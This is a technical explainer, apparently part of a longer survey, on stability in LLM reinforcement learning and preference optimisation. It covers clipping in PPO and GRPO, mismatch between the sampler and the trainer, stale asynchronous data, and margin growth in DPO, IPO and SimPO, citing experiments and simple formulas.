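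The share of clipped tokens does not by itself determine how well a method performs. BandPO clipped about as many tokens as the symmetric clip and still did better. GSPO and the all-quadrant rule both clipped more than GRPO and outscored it. These results suggest that discarding gradients is not harmful in itself.

Qi and colleagues tested the value of rare tokens more directly. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on mathematics with a verifier, using GRPO with DAPO's interval, and then removed the limits only for tokens with a probability below 0.1. The model learned noticeably faster, and removing both limits worked better than removing either one alone. Removing just the upper limit for these tokens kept entropy high but barely sped up learning. Removing just the lower limit made learning much faster at first, but then entropy collapsed and the reward fell. These results support the claim that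 clipping wastes signals from rare tokens, but suggest that DAPO addresses only part of the problem by focusing on the upper limit.

The stress test also shows which updates caused the collapse. Qi and colleagues took the policy gradient without any limits, which had collapsed, and blocked only updates that pushed down a bad token whose probability had already fallen by at least 0.5. This stabilised training, although it affected at most 0.5% of updates. With the threshold raised to 0.8, training still collapsed. A token's probability can fall by 0.5 only if it started at 0.5 or above, so the harmful updates all involved tokens that were likely under the sampling policy. Capping the ratio, which mostly weakens the signal from rare tokens, made training collapse sooner.

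These two experiments suggest that the opposing camps disagree partly because they are describing different tokens. Rare tokens appear to carry useful signals, while the worst instability came from repeatedly penalising common ones. PPO's ratio limit restricts updates to rare tokens more tightly than updates to common ones. But both experiments used models of under 2 billion parameters and took their rewards from a verifier, so they don't show whether rare tokens are as informative when the reward comes from a noisy model of human preferences.

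## What limits an update when data are fresh or stale?

The clips in PPO, GRPO and their successors compare the current policy with an earlier one. If a developer generates a batch, takes one gradient step on it and discards it, the two policies are identical when the gradient is calculated. Every probability ratio is then exactly 1, so no token is outside the clipping interval, and each token's gradient weight is its advantage. GSPO's averaged ratio is also 1, and the divergence that DPPO measures is zero.

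Only the learning rate, gradient-norm clipping and any penalty for moving away from the reference policy still limit the step, and none of them caps the change in a particular token's probability. The clip on the probability ratio does not prevent the step from raising a token's probability from 0.01 to 0.5.

Clipping can affect an update when developers take several steps per batch, either by passing over the whole batch repeatedly or by splitting it into smaller batches and taking one step on each. Suppose they split 128 prompts into two halves. The ratios are 1 for the first half, so clipping has no effect there. The policy has changed by the second step, so clipping can affect responses in the second half, which is at most half of the total.

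### Removing the correction and the clip separately

In PPO's gradient weight, the ratio determines whether the clip removes a token. It also multiplies the advantage of every token that remains, which is called the *importance correction*. Zhang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Is the Importance Ratio Necessary for Stable Reinforcement Learning in LLMs?*, removed these two functions one at a time. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on Countdown, a task where the model must combine given numbers by arithmetic to reach a target. They used a verifier for the rewards and split the batches into two halves as described above.

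Over 300 steps, GRPO trained almost as well without the correction as with the full method, but it became unstable without the clip. DAPO and GSPO also remained stable without the correction. Removing either one lowered Dr. GRPO's final reward only slightly, from 0.74 with the full method to 0.71 without the correction and 0.73 without the clip. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to smaller updates, because Dr. GRPO does not divide by the group's standard deviation. But they used AdamW, which cancels most of any uniform reduction in the gradients, so their explanation is incomplete.

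They also tried an objective with neither a ratio nor a clip, modelled on the GPG method. Training collapsed within about 120 to 180 steps in both runs, but a strong enough KL penalty toward the reference policy stabilised it.

With two steps per batch, most ratios stay near 1, so replacing them with 1 changes little. The bias from leaving out the correction grows as the policy moves away from the one that generated the data, so these results do not show that the correction is unnecessary in general.

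### A limit for single-step training

When Zhang and colleagues took only one step per batch on Countdown, GRPO's reward rose at first and then collapsed within 800 steps, and the policy moved far from the reference. A KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.001, the only value they tried in this setting, did not prevent the collapse, and the reward fell to zero around step 900. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, trained on mathematics problems with a verifier, also declined sharply late in single-step training.

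Their proposed remedy is Likelihood-Gated Policy Optimization (LGPO), which ignores a response if the current policy is already very confident in it. A response contributes to the update only if

$$\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_t \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) \le \tau.$$

They set $\tau = -0.15$, which corresponds to a geometric mean token probability of 0.86. The rule needs no probabilities from an older policy, so it also works on the first step.

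The motivation is a formula for the smallest KL divergence that results when one token's probability $p$ changes by a small amount $\delta$:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} \approx \frac{\delta^2}{2p(1-p)}.$$

Changing a token's probability by 0.001 causes about 25 times as much divergence at $p = 0.99$ as at $p = 0.5$. But a gradient step usually changes the probability much less at 0.99 than at 0.5. Zhang and colleagues reply that AdamW makes step sizes insensitive to the size of the gradient. However, AdamW rescales the combined gradient of the batch, not each response's contribution, so the formula does not fully explain why the gate works.

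The experiments are stronger evidence for the gate than the formula is. LGPO remained stable in single-step training on both tasks, whereas discarding the same share of responses at random led to collapse within 100 steps. Training also collapsed when the gate removed only confident responses with positive advantages, so the gate has to remove confident failures as well. This agrees with the stress test by Qi and colleagues, in which repeatedly penalising likely tokens caused the collapse.

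On Countdown, the gate removed 24.7% of tokens. Almost half of these had an advantage of zero and would have contributed nothing anyway, and only 6.1% had a positive advantage. On mathematics problems with four steps per batch, LGPO averaged 26.0 across four benchmarks against GRPO's 25.5 with the 3-billion-parameter model, and 34.0 against 33.0 with the smaller one. One pass over the data took 2.85 hours instead of 3.37 because LGPO did not have to recalculate the older policy's probabilities. The threshold needs to be chosen carefully, because training collapsed early with looser settings, while with tighter ones it levelled off at a lower reward and later became unstable.

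### When the sampler and the trainer disagree

Data are often not fully fresh even in single-step training, because developers usually generate responses with a fast inference program such as vLLM and compute gradients with a different program. Both load the same parameters, but they may round numbers differently or add them in a different order, so the sampler's probability $q$ for a token differs slightly from the trainer's probability $p$. Many developers also run the sampler at lower numerical precision to save time, which increases the difference.

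Most of these differences are tiny, but *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) reports tokens whose log-probabilities differed by nearly 1, a factor of about 2.7 in probability. If the trainer recalculates the old probabilities itself, the ratio on the first step is 1 by construction, so the clip cannot respond to the mismatch. If the trainer uses the probabilities the sampler recorded, the first-step ratio includes the mismatch, and the clip may remove some tokens before the policy has changed.

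Small errors also add up over a response. Suppose the log-probabilities of 1,000 tokens are each off by 0.02. If the errors have random signs, they typically sum to about 0.6, and the two programs disagree about the response's probability by a factor of 1.9. If all the errors have the same sign, they sum to 20, and the factor is 485 million. Real errors tend to favour one direction, because the average of $\log q - \log p$ over tokens that the sampler chose equals the KL divergence from $q$ to $p$, which is never negative.

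Li, Zhou and Lan (2026) measured a log-probability error of about 0.02 per token with an 8-bit sampler in *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*. On long responses the error added up to 8.9, which changes the response's probability by a factor of about 7,300. This total stayed constant during training, and the remaining bias in the corrected gradient was no larger than ordinary gradient noise. A large error in a response's probability therefore does not always distort the update.

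A mismatch between the sampler's and the trainer's probabilities can still be enough to make training collapse. *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch* introduces VeXact, a sampler whose probabilities match the trainer's exactly, and compares it with vLLM. The comparison used single-step training on mathematics problems, with a verifier and the plain policy gradient without a clip. After step 280, a 30-billion-parameter model's training reward fell from 0.574 to 0.255 with vLLM but kept rising with VeXact, reaching 0.753. A 1.7-billion-parameter model showed the same contrast. In a separate GRPO experiment with four steps per batch, only the run with VeXact stayed stable.

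These results suggest that sampler mismatch could partly or fully explain the single-step collapses that Zhang and colleagues observed. They attribute the collapses to the inactive clip, but the VeXact runs had no clip and stayed stable, and Zhang and colleagues did not repeat their experiment with an exactly matched sampler. Mismatch does not always cause collapse, however. Marek and Ryabinin (2026), in *Score Centering Stabilizes Off-policy Reinforcement Learning*, trained a 30-billion-parameter model on mathematics for 800 steps with a mildly compressed sampler, and the plain policy gradient remained stable.

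### Why expert routing makes it worse

That 30-billion-parameter model is a *mixture-of-experts* model. Its layers contain many small subnetworks, called experts, and a router sends each token to the few with the highest scores. If two experts score 0.301 and 0.300 for the last available place, a rounding error of 0.002 can change which one the router picks. The token then passes through different parameters, so a tiny numerical difference can change the output substantially.

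Most tokens are not that close to a tie, which would explain why the largest errors are rare. *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the errors in mixture-of-experts models as having a heavy upper tail, meaning unusually large ratios of $p$ to $q$ are more common than the typical error would suggest.

*Routing replay* records which experts the sampler used and makes the trainer use the same ones. This removes routing differences but leaves other rounding errors. Replay may not always be necessary. verl's *Divergence Proximal Policy Optimization (DPPO)* (2026), a documentation page for a widely used training library, reports stable training of a 30-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model with DPPO and no routing replay. The smaller VeXact experiment used a model without experts, so routing is not the only source of harmful mismatch.

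### Data from an older policy

Responses vary greatly in length, and a synchronous system must wait for the longest one before updating the policy. *Asynchronous training* avoids this wait by generating responses and updating the policy at the same time, so the trainer receives responses from an older policy. Their *lag* is the number of updates made to the policy since it generated them.

*Where Does Staleness Accumulate?* (2026) separates the lag that builds up during generation from the lag that builds up while a finished response waits for the trainer. One response can contain tokens from several versions of the policy. If the sampler begins a response with version 100 and finishes it with version 103, and the trainer uses it at version 106, the first tokens have a lag of 6 versions and the last ones a lag of 3.

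Clipping limits the gap between the current policy and the one that generated a token only if the ratio's denominator comes from the generating policy. Some implementations instead use the trainer's policy from just before the current batch. The ratio then starts at 1 even if the data are 30 updates old, and the clip limits only the movement since that batch began. *Stale but Stable* (2026) proposes a narrower clipping interval for the stalest tokens, so that the policy moves less on the least reliable data.

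Rounding errors stay roughly constant during training, but errors from lag can compound. Li and colleagues show that stale data bias the next update, which moves the policy further from the sampler and increases the bias again. This repeats until the sampler receives new parameters.

### Weighting, masking and discarding

Importance weighting corrects both problems in principle by multiplying each token's contribution by $p/q$. Suppose the sampler gives a token a probability of 0.1% and the trainer gives it 1%. The token appears in the data a tenth as often as it should, and a weight of 10 corrects this bias. The weight also adds variance, because the token appears in a given batch by chance and counts ten times when it does.

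Weights for whole responses also correct for the text before each token, but they vary far more than per-token weights, so the batch is equivalent to fewer equally weighted responses. The *effective sample size*, $1/\mathbb{E}_q[(p/q)^2]$, gives that smaller number as a fraction of the batch. If the log weights are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 2, it is only 1.8%, so 1,000 responses are equivalent to about 18 equally weighted ones.

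*Truncated importance sampling* replaces weights above a cap with the cap. With a cap of 2, the token in the example gets a fifth of its correct weight. This reduces variance but introduces bias, mostly on tokens that the sampler chose too rarely. *Masking* gives tokens beyond the cap a weight of zero, which removes their variance but also prevents the policy from learning from them.

Some systems reject a whole response if its total mismatch is too large. This also discards tokens with little mismatch, and the smaller batch makes the gradient noisier. Mismatch can accumulate over more tokens in long responses, so a fixed limit on the total removes them more often. Discarding responses by age also tends to remove longer ones. In *DORA* (2026), an asynchronous system with a maximum lag of 3, responses that were one version old had a median length of 1,495 tokens, compared with 1,015 for fresh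 ones.

In the GRPO experiments that used VeXact as the benchmark, combining token truncation with rejection of whole responses came closest to the exactly matched sampler. However, *Beyond Precision* (2026) reports that truncation and masking sometimes only delay the collapse.

*Score centring*, proposed by Marek and Ryabinin, corrects for a mismatch between the sampling and training programs without using a ratio. If every response receives a reward of 1, there is nothing to learn, and the expected update is zero when the programs match. When they don't match, tokens that the sampler favours appear too often, and the update pulls the policy toward the sampler's errors. Score centring subtracts this expected pull at every token. The correction does not depend on which token the sampler chose, so it avoids the variance of large weights. Some bias remains because the sampler still determines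 which texts the policy learns from.

Li and colleagues compared these corrections on Countdown with Qwen3-0.6B and a verifier. In one condition the sampler used 8-bit numbers. In the other it kept its initial parameters for all 40 training steps, so the lag reached 39 updates. Each figure is the accuracy in percent after training, on 64 test problems with eight attempts each:

| Method | 8-bit sampler | Stale sampler |
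|---|---|---|
| No correction | 26.4 | 0.2 |
| PPO, ratio measured from the start of each batch | 26.2 | 0.0 |
| Truncated importance sampling | 43.2 | 20.9 |
| Score centring | 46.5 | 12.2 |
| Both corrections | 46.0 | 32.0 |

The model scored 8.2% before training and 46.5% after training on fresh data from a matched sampler. Score centring fully made up for the 8-bit errors, but no method made up for the stale data. The PPO runs took four steps per batch and the uncorrected runs took one, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of the clip.

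On a larger model, Qwen3-1.7B, training with truncated importance sampling began to diverge from on-policy training at step 11, when the effective sample size fell below one half. Li and colleagues therefore propose updating the sampler's parameters when the effective sample size falls that low. In their runs, this prevented collapses that corrections to individual tokens had failed to prevent.

### How much staleness is too much?

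The answer depends on the learning rate, since eight small updates may change a policy less than one large one. Song, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Collapse in Asynchronous GRPO*, varied both on Llama models with 1 and 3 billion parameters. They used mathematics problems, a verifier and ordinary GRPO without extra corrections for staleness. The sampler received new parameters every 8, 16 or 32 updates, so the maximum lag was 7, 15 or 31. The table gives the update at which training collapsed, which was the same for both models:

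| Updates between refreshes | Learning rate $10^{-6}$ | $5\times10^{-7}$ | $2\times10^{-7}$ | $10^{-7}$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 32 | 64 | stable | stable |
| 16 | 32 | 64 | 160 | stable |
| 32 | 32 | 64 | 160 | 320 |

Runs were stable when the refresh interval multiplied by the learning rate was at most $1.6\times10^{-6}$ and collapsed when it was at least $3.2\times10^{-6}$. Among the runs that collapsed, the time of collapse depended only on the learning rate. Halving the rate doubled the time, so an unstable run can appear stable for longer at a lower rate. The times are approximate because Song and colleagues could date a collapse only to a refresh of the sampler. Most settings had one seed, but three seeds of the 3-billion-parameter model gave the same collapse times at the longest refresh interval.

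*GAC* (2026) tested lags of 0, 8, 16 and 32 updates and found that GRPO became less stable as the lag grew. *DORA* reports no loss of quality with a maximum lag of 3. However, its analysis compares the success rates of fresh and stale responses to problems of similar difficulty, and does not show how training on those responses would have changed the policy.

Mroueh, Dupuis and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Group Relative Policy Optimization*, found that stale data could be useful. They refreshed the sampler every 10 updates, for a maximum lag of 9, and trained on new responses at every step. When they trained a 0.5-billion-parameter model on GSM8K with a verifier, this version of GRPO was stable and reached 50% accuracy, while on-policy GRPO was unstable and peaked at 45%. On a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on harder mathematics, the two performed about equally, averaging 84.7%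 and 85.2% on MATH-500 during training.

The GSM8K runs stayed stable even though their refresh interval multiplied by their learning rate was $5\times10^{-5}$, about sixteen times the smallest value at which the Llama models collapsed. Song and colleagues' threshold therefore does not carry over to other models and settings. The GSM8K runs' reference penalty of 0.1 and context of only 200 tokens probably both helped.

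The higher GSM8K score is weak evidence that stale data are better than fresh. On-policy GRPO also reached 50% when Mroueh and colleagues masked groups whose responses all received the same reward. This removed only those groups' reference penalty from the objective.

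## Does DPO's saturating loss keep the policy close to its start?

DPO usually trains on a fixed set of pairs, often written by other models, so it has no sampling policy to clip against. Its updates shrink because the loss has a large gradient on pairs that the policy ranks wrongly and a progressively smaller one on pairs that it already ranks correctly. This limits how much each pair changes the policy at each step, but the policy can still drift far through small updates. That is true even though DPO takes its coefficient β from the KL penalty toward the reference policy.

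### From a KL penalty to a loss on pairs

Solving the KL-regularised optimum for the reward lets DPO replace each score in the Bradley-Terry model with β times the response's log-ratio, $h(y) = \log \pi(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$. The probability that a labeller prefers $y_w$ becomes $\sigma(\beta\Delta)$, where

$$\Delta = h(y_w) - h(y_l)$$

is the DPO margin. DPO puts the trainable policy $\pi_\theta$ in place of the unknown optimum and minimises the negative logarithm of the probability of the observed choice:

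$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma(\beta\Delta).$$

Training normally starts with the policy equal to the reference, so every margin is 0 and every pair has a loss of $\log 2$, about 0.69.

The DPO loss depends only on how the ratio between the probabilities of the two responses in a pair has changed from the reference policy, whereas the KL penalty in reinforcement learning applies to whatever the policy generates. Suppose the reference policy gives the polite email to the professor a probability of 20%, the curt one 20% and all other answers 60%. One trained policy gives them 38%, 1.9% and 60.1%, and another gives them 2%, 0.1% and 97.9%. Under both trained policies, the polite email is 20 times as probable as the curt one, so the margin is 3.0 and the loss is the same. But under the second, the preferred answer's probability has fallen by nine tenths, and the KL divergence from the reference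 is about twice as large as under the first.

The finite optimum can also disappear. If 90% of labellers prefer the polite email, the loss is lowest where $\sigma(\beta\Delta) = 0.9$, which gives a margin $\Delta$ of about 22 when $\beta = 0.1$. If the dataset contains only one label for the pair, the observed preference rate is 100%, so a larger margin always gives a lower loss.

### The gradient weight

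Differentiating the loss gives the update direction for one pair:

$$-\nabla_\theta L_{\text{DPO}} = \beta\,\sigma(-\beta\Delta)\,\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)\big].$$

The gradient weight $\beta\,\sigma(-\beta\Delta)$ never exceeds β. With $\beta = 0.1$, it starts at 0.05 and falls to 0.027 at a margin of 10 and 0.005 at a margin of 30. No pair can have a weight as large in magnitude as the −40 that PPO gives a bad token whose ratio has risen to 40. But the largest weights go to pairs that the policy ranks opposite to their labels, including pairs with a wrong label.

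Xu, Seyfioglu and Bouyarmane (2026), in *Margin Dynamics for Large Language Model Alignment*, worked out how the margin grows under this weight. They assume that the policy can give only two responses, each with its own logit, and that training takes infinitely small steps. With the learning rate absorbed into the unit of time, the margin follows

$$\frac{d\Delta}{dt} = \beta\,\sigma(-\beta\Delta).$$

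If the two responses start out equally probable, the margin starts at 0 and the solution is

$$e^{\beta\Delta} + \beta\Delta = \beta^2 t + 1.$$

With $\beta = 0.1$, the margin reaches 10 after about 272 time units, 20 after 839, 30 after 2,209 and 100 after 2.2 million. Its growth becomes very slow but never stops.

In this small example, the margin's later growth hardly affects what the policy writes. At a margin of 10, the rejected response has a probability of only 1 in 22,000. The policy's KL divergence from the reference is then 0.6926, and its upper limit is $\log 2$, or 0.6931. A language model has many more responses, and the equation leaves out how the parameter changes that widen one pair's margin also alter the probabilities of the others.

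### Losses with a finite target

Identity Preference Optimization (IPO) replaces the sigmoid with a square:

$$L_{\text{IPO}} = \Big(\Delta - \frac{1}{2\tau}\Big)^2.$$

With $\tau = 0.1$, the target margin is 5, and the gradient moves the margin towards it from either side. Xu and colleagues multiply this loss by $\tau^2$, which makes the weight $\tau - 2\tau^2\Delta$. With this weight, the margin in the two-response model covers half the distance to its target in about 35 time units and 95% in 150.

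Label noise gives DPO a finite target as well. Suppose a share ε of the labels is flipped at random. The average weight is then $\beta\,(1 - \varepsilon - \sigma(\beta\Delta))$, which is zero at

$$\Delta^* = \frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{1-\varepsilon}{\varepsilon}.$$

With $\beta = 0.1$ and 5% of labels flipped, the margin is 29. Under the same noise, IPO's target only shifts from $1/(2\tau)$ to $(1-2\varepsilon)/(2\tau)$. The average applies only if correct and flipped labels act on the same margin. If each pair occurs once and the model can memorise which pairs have flipped labels, it can push those margins the wrong way without limit.

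*Label smoothing* avoids this problem by treating every label as if it had a probability ε of being wrong, so each pair has the finite target on its own. DPO with label smoothing is known as cDPO. The weights below are for $\beta = \tau = 0.1$ and $\varepsilon = 0.05$, with positive numbers raising the margin:

| Margin | DPO | IPO | cDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| −30 | 0.095 | 0.7 | 0.090 |
| 0 | 0.050 | 0.1 | 0.045 |
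| 10 | 0.027 | −0.1 | 0.022 |
| 30 | 0.005 | −0.5 | −0.0003 |
| 100 | 0.000005 | −1.9 | −0.005 |

DPO bounds the weight but not the margin. IPO gives the margin a target, but its weight grows without limit as the margin moves away from that target. Label smoothing bounds the weight and also gives the margin a target. However, if updates on other pairs carry a margin past the target, smoothing does little to bring it back, because the weight in that direction never exceeds $\beta\varepsilon$, here 0.005.

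### Do real margins follow the equation?

Xu and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on 500 problems from the MATH set, each with one correct and one incorrect solution, so the preferences came from checking answers. They used AdamW and LoRA, which trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged, and set β and τ to 0.1. After 2,000 steps, DPO's average margin was 1,540, while IPO's was oscillating around its target of 5. On six other models, DPO's margins reached 204 to 629, and IPO's ended between 0.5 and 7.2. DPO's margin grew unpredictably even on one model, ranging from 152 to 2,219 after 1,000 steps across four random seeds.

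The two losses clearly differ, but IPO did not reliably reach its target margin. Xu and colleagues varied τ to set targets of 50, 25, 10, 5 and 2.5, and measured margins of 45.9, 26.2, 8.0, 3.3 and 4.9 respectively. On the full MATH training set, the margin ended at 0.4 instead of 5.

DPO's margins are much larger than the two-response equation can explain. At a margin of 1,540 with $\beta = 0.1$, a pair's own weight is about $10^{-68}$, and the equation would take about $10^{69}$ time units to reach that margin. Something else must have kept the margins growing. One candidate is the influence of other pairs through the shared parameters. Another is AdamW, which divides each step by the recent size of the gradient, so the steps need not shrink much if the weights of all pairs fade together. Xu and colleagues treat AdamW as a change in the speed of time. They conclude that it preserves the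 difference between bounded and unbounded margins but not the rate of growth, which is a serious concession because slow growth is the only restraint that DPO's equation offers.

In a separate test that gave the policy 2, 4, 8 or 16 responses per prompt, margins grew in every case. A logarithmic curve fitted the growth better than a straight line with 4 and 16 responses, but the straight line fitted better with 8. Each curve had only six measurements, so these fits are weak evidence about the shape of the growth.

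The theory did better on label noise. Xu and colleagues fitted one calibration parameter, an effective β, to the run without noise, and then used it to predict the final margins of the noisy runs. It came out at β/4.4:

| Labels flipped | Target with $\beta = 0.1$ | Target with fitted β | Measured margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | none | none | 1,041 |
| 5% | 29 | 130 | 114 |
| 10% | 22 | 97 | 97 |
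| 20% | 14 | 61 | 64 |

The formula gets the effect of noise about right once the scale is fitted, but the scale changes with the dataset, and Xu and colleagues have no way to predict it. On the full MATH set, the effective β was about β/1.9.

They also show why a well-ranked pair can lose its margin again. As its weight fades, the gradient comes mostly from harder pairs. If their updates lower the well-ranked pair's margin, its own gradient does little to counteract them until the margin has fallen far enough for the weight to recover. Among 50 training pairs that they tracked during ordinary DPO, the margins of four rose above 100 and then fell back below it. Like PPO's clip, saturation therefore removes a sample's own gradient but does not prevent updates from other samples from changing the policy on it.

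### When both responses lose probability

Likelihood displacement is common in DPO. Three research groups reported in 2024 that the probabilities of both the preferred and rejected responses tend to fall during training. In *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, Ren and Sutherland (2025) asked where the lost probability goes.

Their answer, which they call the *squeezing effect*, comes from the way a model turns logits into probabilities. Suppose the policy is choosing one token, and an update lowers the probability of token $l$. With a step size of η, gradient descent lowers the logit of $l$ by $\eta(1-\pi_l)$ and raises every other token's logit by η times that token's probability. The most probable token therefore gains the most. Take four tokens and $\eta = 1$:

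| Token | Before | After pushing D down |
|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 95.7% |
| B | 6% | 2.8% |
| C | 3% | 1.3% |
| D | 1% | 0.2% |

D lost only about 0.8 percentage points, but A gained 5.7, and most of that came from B and C. If the update had pushed down A instead, A would have fallen to 88.6% and the other three would have gained. Penalising responses the policy would hardly ever write therefore takes the most probability from responses that weren't penalised. Such unlikely responses are common when another model or a person wrote the pairs.

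The table shows only half of a DPO update, since DPO also pushes up the preferred response. If both responses were single tokens, the two halves would cancel on all the other logits, and the preferred token would always gain probability. In longer responses, the tokens after the first difference have different preceding text, so the halves no longer cancel exactly. Ren and Sutherland acknowledge that the effect is more complicated in longer responses, and they prove it only for a simple classifier.

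The experiments trained language models with 0.4 to 2.8 billion parameters on 5,000 pairs from either Anthropic-HH, which contains human preferences, or UltraFeedback, which contains ratings by another model. They tracked the probabilities of several kinds of text for 500 of the prompts during training. The margin between preferred and rejected responses grew as intended, but the log-probabilities of both fell. The log-probabilities of rephrased versions of the preferred response, which never appeared in training, fell faster than that of the response itself.

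Ren and Sutherland looked for the missing probability by recording the policy's most probable token at each position in the preferred response. Over eight epochs (passes over the data), the average log-probability of this sequence of top choices rose from −113 to −63. So training raised the probability of tokens that were already the most likely, whether or not people would prefer them. They suggest this is why models sometimes repeat phrases after long DPO training, but they did not test the link directly.

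Their remedy is counter-intuitive. Before DPO, they fine-tune the model to imitate both the preferred and the rejected responses. This makes the rejected responses more probable, so pushing them down later squeezes less probability out of the alternatives. They compared the resulting model with one that had first imitated only the preferred responses. Both then received the same DPO training. The table gives the new model's win rates, with two other language models as judges:

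| DPO epochs | ChatGPT as judge | Claude 3 as judge |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 47% | 47% |
| 2 | 65% | 52% |
| 4 | 69% | 60% |
| 6 | 67% | 54% |

The new model starts out slightly worse, as expected after training on rejected answers, but ends up better. The size of its advantage differs between the two judges, and under both it shrinks after the fourth epoch.

Another option is to generate the pairs with the current policy, so that the policy is likely to write the rejected responses. A third is to give the rejected response less weight by multiplying its term by a factor $\gamma$ below 1. The preferred response then loses probability only when $\gamma\, g_w \cdot g_l$ exceeds $\lVert g_w \rVert^2$, where $g_w$ and $g_l$ are the log-probability gradients of the preferred and rejected responses.

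Xu and colleagues tried this factor for a different reason, to keep hard pairs from dominating the gradient. On 50 hard MATH training pairs, the policy ranked the correct solution first 66% of the time with $\gamma = 0$, 91% with 0.25, 97% with 0.5 and 87% with 0.75, compared with 89% for ordinary DPO. Most of these figures are averages over two or three seeds. An intermediate value worked best, but the drop at 0.75 was not much larger than the variation between seeds, since ordinary DPO alone ranged from 82% to 98%. Ranking accuracy also doesn't measure whether the preferred solutions kept their probability.

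### SimPO: saturation without a reference

Simple Preference Optimization (SimPO) has no reference policy, so its loss does not depend on where the policy started. The loss is $-\log\sigma(\beta m - \gamma_0)$, where the margin $m$ is the average log-probability per token of the preferred response minus that of the rejected one, and $\gamma_0$ sets a minimum target for $\beta m$. Each pair's gradient has weight $\beta\,\sigma(\gamma_0 - \beta m)$, which shrinks as the margin grows, as in DPO. DPO gives every pair the same weight at the start of training, but SimPO gives a small weight to pairs that the starting model already ranks well.

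When Xu and colleagues trained on the 500 MATH problems, the measured divergence from the starting model grew 214-fold under SimPO, which has no reference model, and 2.6-fold under DPO. SimPO also averages over tokens, which changes the size of its updates, so the missing reference may not explain the whole difference.

Xu and colleagues also trained an 8-billion-parameter model on 60,000 UltraFeedback pairs using SimPO with label smoothing, which gives the loss a finite target. As the theory predicts, the final margin fell with more smoothing, from 1,605 with $\varepsilon = 0.01$ to 832 with 0.05 and 341 with 0.2. These margins are roughly 20 to 35 times the predicted targets. The researchers again attribute the gap to the effective β, but here it would have to be far below β/4.4, even though it had moved closer to β when they went from 500 MATH problems to the full set.

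The sweep also does not show that smoothing stops the margin from growing. For SimPO without smoothing, the paper reports only that the margin was above 500 and still growing, and three of the five smoothed runs ended above 500. At $\beta = 0.1$ the target itself is extreme. SimPO measures its margin per token, so a margin of 29 would make the average token of the preferred response trillions of times as probable as that of the rejected one.

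A comparison after UltraFeedback training gives a better idea of whether finite targets help in practice. It uses IFEval, which checks by program whether a model follows exact instructions. Apart from the starting models, each score is the mean of five seeds:

| Method | Reference | Finite target | DeepSeek-R1 8B | Qwen3.5 9B | Ministral-3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | – | – | 63.1 | 59.8 | 70.3 |
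| DPO | yes | no | 65.1 | 60.6 | 71.9 |
| cDPO | yes | yes | 64.1 | 59.8 | 70.6 |
| IPO | yes | yes | 64.2 | 59.7 | 70.3 |
| SimPO | no | no | 66.5 | 60.9 | 73.9 |
| SimPO with smoothing | no | yes | 66.8 | 61.4 | 76.5 |

Smoothing helped SimPO on all three models, though the gain on the first was within the noise. Smoothing made DPO slightly worse on all three. IPO improved on the starting model in only one of the three cases, perhaps because a target of 5 for a whole response limits how much it can learn. A finite margin therefore doesn't help by itself, at least at these default settings.

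### The two roles of β in DPO

Lowering β does not always let the policy move further from the reference, though developers often expect it to because β comes from the KL penalty. Kruzhilov (2026), in *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO*, shows that this happens because β has two effects. It sets the preference scale, which is how large a pair's margin must be before the loss saturates. It also multiplies the gradient, so a smaller β makes every update smaller. At the start of training, every pair has a gradient weight of exactly β/2. In Kruzhilov's runs, the initial gradient was proportional to β to within about 2% over a 20-fold range of β.

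Suppose training on a pair effectively stops when its weight falls below some small tolerance κ, which stands for gradient noise, the falling learning rate and the limited length of training. Solving $\beta\,\sigma(-\beta\Delta) = \kappa$ gives the margin at which it stops:

$$\Delta_{\text{stop}} = \frac{1}{\beta}\log\Big(\frac{\beta}{\kappa} - 1\Big), \qquad \beta > 2\kappa.$$

If β is at most 2κ, the initial weight is already at or below the tolerance, so the policy hardly moves. Kruzhilov calls this range the dead zone. As β increases beyond it, the stopping margin rises to a peak at about $\beta = 4.6\kappa$ and then declines.

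He tested the formula on HelpSteer3, a set of human preferences, by training a 4-billion-parameter model with LoRA at a fixed learning rate. The optimiser was plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which doesn't rescale the gradient. The largest margins occurred near $\beta = 0.00275$, which implies a κ of about 0.0006:

| β | Stopping margin from the formula | Measured average margin | KL from reference, per token |
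|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0005 | dead zone | 16 | 0.04 |
| 0.001 | dead zone | 28 | 0.35 |
| 0.002 | 424 | 122 | 0.83 |
| 0.0025 | 461 | 152 | 1.00 |
| 0.01 | 275 | 75 | 0.54 |
| 0.04 | 105 | 29 | 0.13 |
| 0.3 | 21 | 12 | 0.01 |

The measured margins rise and fall roughly as the formula predicts, but are only about a third as large. Kruzhilov took κ from the same runs, so the position of the peak is not an independent test of the formula. The policy still moves in the dead zone, since the run with $\beta = 0.001$ moved further from the reference than the run with $\beta = 0.04$.

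These figures also show that DPO can drift far from its start, since a KL divergence of 1 per token adds up to about 200 over a 200-token response. The policy stayed closer with β in the usual range of 0.01 to 0.2, partly because of the learning rate. Any change that lowers κ, such as a higher learning rate or longer training, raises the stopping margin at every β.

AdamW largely removes the second role of β, because dividing by the recent gradient size cancels a constant factor. The cancellation fails only when the gradients are so small that AdamW's stabilising constant, $10^{-8}$ by default, dominates the denominator. Kruzhilov estimates that this happens when β is below about $10^{-6}$ for this model early in training on UltraFeedback. At ordinary values, β therefore mainly sets the preference scale under AdamW, and a smaller β tends to allow a larger margin.

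Lowering τ in IPO can increase or decrease the step size, depending on how a developer writes the loss. Lowering it from 0.1 to 0.01 makes the initial gradient ten times larger if the loss is $(\Delta - 1/(2\tau))^2$, but ten times smaller in the rescaled form that Xu and colleagues analyse. Both forms have the same minimum.

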